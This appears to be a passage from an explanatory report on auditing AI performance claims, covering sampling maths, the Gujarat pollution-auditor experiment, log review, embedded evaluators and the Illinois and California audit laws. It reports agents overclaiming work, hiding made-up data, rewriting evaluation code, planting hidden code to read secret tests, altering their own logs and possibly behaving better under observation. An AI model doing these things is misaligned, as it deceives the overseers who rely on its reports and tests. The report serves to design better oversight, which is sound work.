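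A program like the one Smyth and colleagues used to track file coverage can check some claims more reliably. A developer could give an agent one reward for the faults it finds and another for reporting its coverage accurately. An agent that opened 41 of 100 files and said so would get the full reward for reporting, but not for the review itself.

Agents might learn to exploit this reward too. Under the lenient standard of the file reviews, an agent could read one line of every file and truthfully report full coverage. Counting the lines an agent read would make this harder, but it could not establish whether the agent understood them.

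Smyth and colleagues did not test whether grading the record reduces overclaiming. They argue that developers need to compare reports with the full record anyway, because otherwise they can't tell whether training has made the claims more accurate or only improved the work. But access to the evidence isn't enough on its own. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the judge could read every sentence of the letter and was still fooled by the false labels. When the model confessed, the judge had a specific failure to check.

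### Asking what was left undone

Instructions take fewer resources than training, and users can write them without the developer's help. Every prompt in the file reviews included a request to explain how the agent had scoped its work, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Since no prompts without the request were tested, the results don't show how much it helped.

A more specific instruction might work better. An agent asked about the scope of its review can answer by describing what it read, whereas an agent asked to list unopened files is being asked directly about what it skipped. Li and colleagues found that their trained model revealed more about its hidden goal when they began with a multiple-choice question and then asked for details, while more open questions led to more denials and refusals. For a file review, the equivalent would be to ask whether the agent opened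 every file, yes or no, and then which ones it didn't open.

The prompt also has to let the agent report problems. GPT-5.2 invented answers about missing images more often when it could reply only in a fixed format, and the agents in *SciIntegrity-Bench* hid made-up data more often when the prompt forbade them to stop. A developer who needs a fixed format can add a field for anything the agent couldn't do or check.

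An agent can still write "none" in that field, either because it has lost track of which files it opened or because it learned in training that clean reports score well. A command that lists the unopened files would help in the first case. But if the harness can produce that list, it can also attach the list to the report, so the user doesn't have to trust the agent to copy it.

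## How should audits of reported performance be designed?

An audit gives a reporter good reason to be accurate if the auditor can see the record, chooses which claims to check after the report is final, doesn't depend on the reporter for future work, and can expect false claims to have consequences.

A bad choice on one of these can cancel a good choice on another. An auditor with access to every log may still hesitate to criticise a developer that decides whether to rehire them, and a fully independent auditor who sees only the finished paper may do no better than chance, as happened with Luo and colleagues' LLM judge.

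### How many claims to check

Checking every claim in a long report usually costs too much, so auditors check a sample. If a share *f* of the claims is false and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5% of claims are false, checking 20 of them has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one false claim, and checking 59 has a 95% chance.

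| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

A sample with no false claims can still leave many undetected. If an auditor checks 59 claims and finds none false, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of all the claims are false. In a report with 10,000 claims, up to about 500 could still be false.

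The formula assumes that the report contains many more claims than the auditor checks. In a report with only 100 claims, five of them false, 45 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false claim in the sample. An auditor who caught only 78% of them, the rate at which Luo and colleagues' judge caught faulty projects when it had the logs, would need 76 checks instead of 59.

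An auditor who finds one false claim also learns little about how many there are. If one claim in a sample of 20 is false, the share of false claims in the whole report could plausibly be anything from 0.1% to 25%. The auditor should normally check more claims before deciding what to do about the report.

### When and how to draw the sample

The reporter has to commit to the report before the auditor draws the sample. Suppose an agent makes 400 claims and knows that the auditor will check the first 20. It could do the work behind those 20 properly, invent the other 380 and pass the audit. It could also pass if it could still edit the report after the auditor picked the sample, by correcting only the claims in it.

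A developer auditing its own agent can save a copy of the report where the agent can't edit it, then have a program randomly pick which claims to check. If the reporter is another company, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the report before the claims are picked. The hash is a short code that stops matching if the text changes. The record used to check the claims needs the same protection, or the reporter could create evidence for only the sampled claims. The auditor doesn't need to hide the probability of a check, because checks can't deter a reporter who doesn't know about them.

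An auditor who samples claims uniformly is as likely to check a claim about the colour of a button as a claim that a payment system is secure. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, ten of them about security, and the auditor can check 30. Under uniform sampling, each claim has a 15% chance of being checked. If the auditor instead checks all ten security claims and 20 of the others at random, the chance for each of the others falls only to about 11%. This is worthwhile if a false security claim would do much more harm than other false claims. It also makes sense if the reporter has more to gain from a false security claim, because offsetting a larger gain requires a higher chance of detection.

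The auditor should still check some minor claims, because otherwise the reporter could safely overstate them. The auditor also needs to correct for the weighting before using the sample to estimate the overall error rate. If a report makes 200 claims, the auditor might check all ten security claims and 20 of the other 190. If two of the security claims and one of the 20 others are false, the raw error rate is 3/30, or 10%. Scaling the second group up to all 190 claims gives an estimate of 2 + 190 × 1/20 = 11.5 false claims out of 200, or just under 6%.

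### Paying pollution auditors differently

The best evidence on who should select and pay an auditor comes from pollution control. Since 1996, plants in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for two years at a randomly selected group of about half of 473 plants.

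They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

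The remaining plants kept the old system, and the researchers ran back-checks at some of them for comparison. These plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than the required measurements would usually have cost. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while 59% of the back-checks were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

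The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although this estimate depended partly on a few extreme readings and shrank to 0.11 when the highest 1% were capped. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants cut pollution where an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

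The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but no group of plants had the other reforms without the payments. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor could keep the higher fee without reporting more accurately if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment.

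They estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that the benefit was $7,300. However, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the reforms didn't significantly change this. Better auditing of reports doesn't address plants or AI developers that don't publish any.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer picks its own evaluator. The developer has reason to prefer a lenient one, and an evaluator who wants more work knows this. The usual safeguards may not be enough, because Gujarat already had several. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certification for false reports.

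An LLM judge has no financial incentive to please a developer, but the developer can still try several judges and keep the one that gives the highest scores. Similarly, the agents that wrote up two conference papers relied on their most lenient AI reviewer. Randomly assigning a judge from an approved list would prevent this and cost almost nothing.

Random assignment of auditors would work less well for human evaluators of the most advanced models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can evaluate a new model properly, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again, so a reputation for leniency could still benefit it. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, for example when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books.

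Back-checks only work for measurements that can be repeated. An auditor can repeat a benchmark test even more easily than a pollution reading, but has no measurement to repeat when checking the claim that a developer manages its risks adequately. For such claims, a bonus for accuracy would in practice reward auditors for agreeing with whoever reviewed their work, which is also the weakness of peer prediction.

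Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day. AI models might also behave better under observation, and leaving a test unannounced doesn't help if the model can recognise it from its content. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it. OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by taking users' conversations with an earlier model and having the new model respond instead.

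Finally, accurate audits changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator acted on them. Audits of an agent in training also need to have consequences. Suppose a grader checks 20% of claims and catches every false one among them, and an accepted claim earns 1 while an admission of failure earns 0.2. By the earlier inequality, the penalty for a caught claim must exceed 3 for admitting failure to earn more on average than overclaiming. If the developer only corrects the false claims it finds, overclaiming will still earn more.

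### Repeating the test

The simplest way to check a benchmark score is to run the test again with the same model version, harness and settings. The auditor should do this several times, since a single run can score high by chance. Reruns can expose invented scores and calculation errors, but they can't correct for questions that leaked into the training data, because the model will do just as well on those each time.

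Secret test sets avoid leaked questions, but they are hard to keep secret. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question the auditor sends. The auditor can replace the questions after each use, run the model elsewhere, or ask the developer not to keep the questions. The auditor must also prevent the model from reading the answers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put hidden code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. The auditor should also limit how many variants a developer may submit, because otherwise the developer can still publish whichever one scored highest by luck.

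Retesting can correct a score inflated by publishing only the best of several results, but it may not prove that the developer did this. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants on 500 questions and publishes the best score, 73%. An auditor then tests that variant on thousands of new questions and gets 70%. A model with a true score of 70% would score 73% or more in about 8% of single tests, so the developer can plausibly say it ran one test and got lucky.

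A developer can register its analysis before testing by filing the model version, the number of runs, the harness and the rules for scoring refusals and cheating. Readers can then compare this plan with what the developer published. The plan should include the scoring rules because they can greatly change the result, as they did for METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

This works only if the developer registers every test. Otherwise it could file ten plans and publish only the result that turned out well. The developer also needs some freedom to depart from a plan, for instance when a task proves impossible, as long as it explains the change in the report.

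### Reading the logs

An auditor can repeat a test exactly and still misunderstand the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result, whether it would succeed in real use, or whether it did something dangerous during the test.

Their main example is the airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, uses a booking database and has to follow a written policy. They examined the logs of 13 models, starting with tasks that nearly every agent failed. LLM judges then read the full logs and the official answers without seeing the grades, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty, including nine in which the official answer was inconsistent with the airline's policy.

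The agents' average chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. These figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the overall average. The higher average is accurate only if those tasks really were faulty. Starting the audit with tasks that agents failed risks excusing some genuine failures, but another team had found many of the same faults. A secret test set would have made such faults much harder for outsiders to find.

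The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar overall scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that reviewers first decide what they want to establish. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with this step, and uses log review on a set of hacking puzzles to check that the evaluation worked as intended. The purpose affects which mistakes matter. A reviewer looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, should worry mostly about missing one, because a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms. A reviewer who wants to measure how often agents cheat should worry about both missed cases and false alarms.

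Next, the reviewer confirms that the logs are complete, including the agent's instructions and the grader's decision. The reviewer then tests the criteria against human judgement on cases not used to write them. Finally, the reviewer compares the behaviour with the results. If nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it did little to inflate the score.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make log review unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. They point to agents that rewrote evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they did. The reviewer is often an LLM judge whose work also needs checking, but they argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests. Their reasoning seems right, but Luo and colleagues' judge flagged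 30% of sound projects even with the logs, so a person should confirm a judge's finding before anyone is punished for it.

Agents have sometimes altered their own records, so software that they can't access should capture the logs. With reliable logs, an auditor can use a program like Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker to confirm the numbers the program can trace, and check the rest by hand. Developers may object to sharing logs because they contain trade secrets, private data or test answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving only independent evaluators access to the full logs.

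### Evaluators inside the company

Access can come with restrictions, as it did in METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and information about internal incidents. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on anything else. They had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check just for confidential material. A larger problem is that readers see only the evaluations that developers allow. If some developers blocked unfavourable evaluations, the published ones would be too favourable on average, even if every sentence in them were true.

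METR also argues that evaluators need deep access to developers' internal systems. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. But a later model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection, and METR says an ordinary pre-release test couldn't rule this out.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work within AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to hosting them and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

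An embedded evaluator could ask for the nine test results that the developer didn't publish, or pick a claim from a system card and ask to see the evidence that afternoon. They could also check figures that depend on private data. For example, OpenAI reported that in about one in 400 real coding tasks taken from its employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Outsiders can't confirm that number without seeing the tasks.

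Embedded evaluators may start to see things the company's way, especially if they hope to work there. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to remain impartial. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, since the same audit firms became more accurate when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. The company also controls the building and can end the arrangement. In the meantime, the evaluator's presence makes people trust the company more, even if the evaluator isn't allowed to publish anything.

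Embedding evaluators with the developer is still worth trying, because some important claims can't be checked from outside. The evaluators should have the right to publish their conclusions without approval. The developer should be allowed to remove only specific confidential details, and should have to mark where it did so. The evaluators also need a fixed term and an outside source of pay. Without these protections, they could be less free than METR was to report what they know, even though they would know more.

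### Illinois, California and the White House

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires yearly independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require such audits, and it did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind. The Act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

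The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These restrictions would make it hard to trace hundreds of reported numbers to their logs.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but they don't stop a developer that dislikes this year's audit from hiring a different auditor next year.

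Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Levi and colleagues explain that if a developer commits a violation, such as not having the audit done, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

The Act doesn't specify how auditors should draw samples. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and it isn't clear what those are for AI models. Under a related California bill, SB 813, a state commission would write standards for AI auditors, according to a state Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

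The Illinois audits cover only the Act's requirements, which concern catastrophic risk. These include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about such risk, so a misreported bioweapons test could come up in an audit, but an inflated coding score would not.

California chose instead to regulate the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The state must set up a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. An auditor can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or other interest would impair the auditor's objectivity. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. But the law doesn't require any developer to have an audit.

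On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Illinois would accept a federal audit requirement in place of its own if the federal one were at least equivalent, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

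| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Law; registration required from 2029 | Signed; voluntary |
| What the auditor sees | All necessary material, possibly without copying or notes | No rule | No binding rule |
| What the auditor samples | Left to professional standards | No rule | No binding rule |
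| Who selects and pays | The developer, with limits on conflicts of interest | Sets who may be an auditor, but not who selects or pays them | An external auditor, with no binding rule on selection or pay |
| What follows a finding | Publication within 30 days; the state may seek penalties for violations | Penalties for auditors who break the rules, none for developers | No legal consequence |

*The entries for AB 1405 follow the bill's official summary.*

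Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of the three takes the selection and payment of auditors away from the company being audited. The Illinois Act already lets a state agency charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering it. Legislators could raise that fee and have the agency use the money to pay auditors, whom the agency could assign from a registry like California's.
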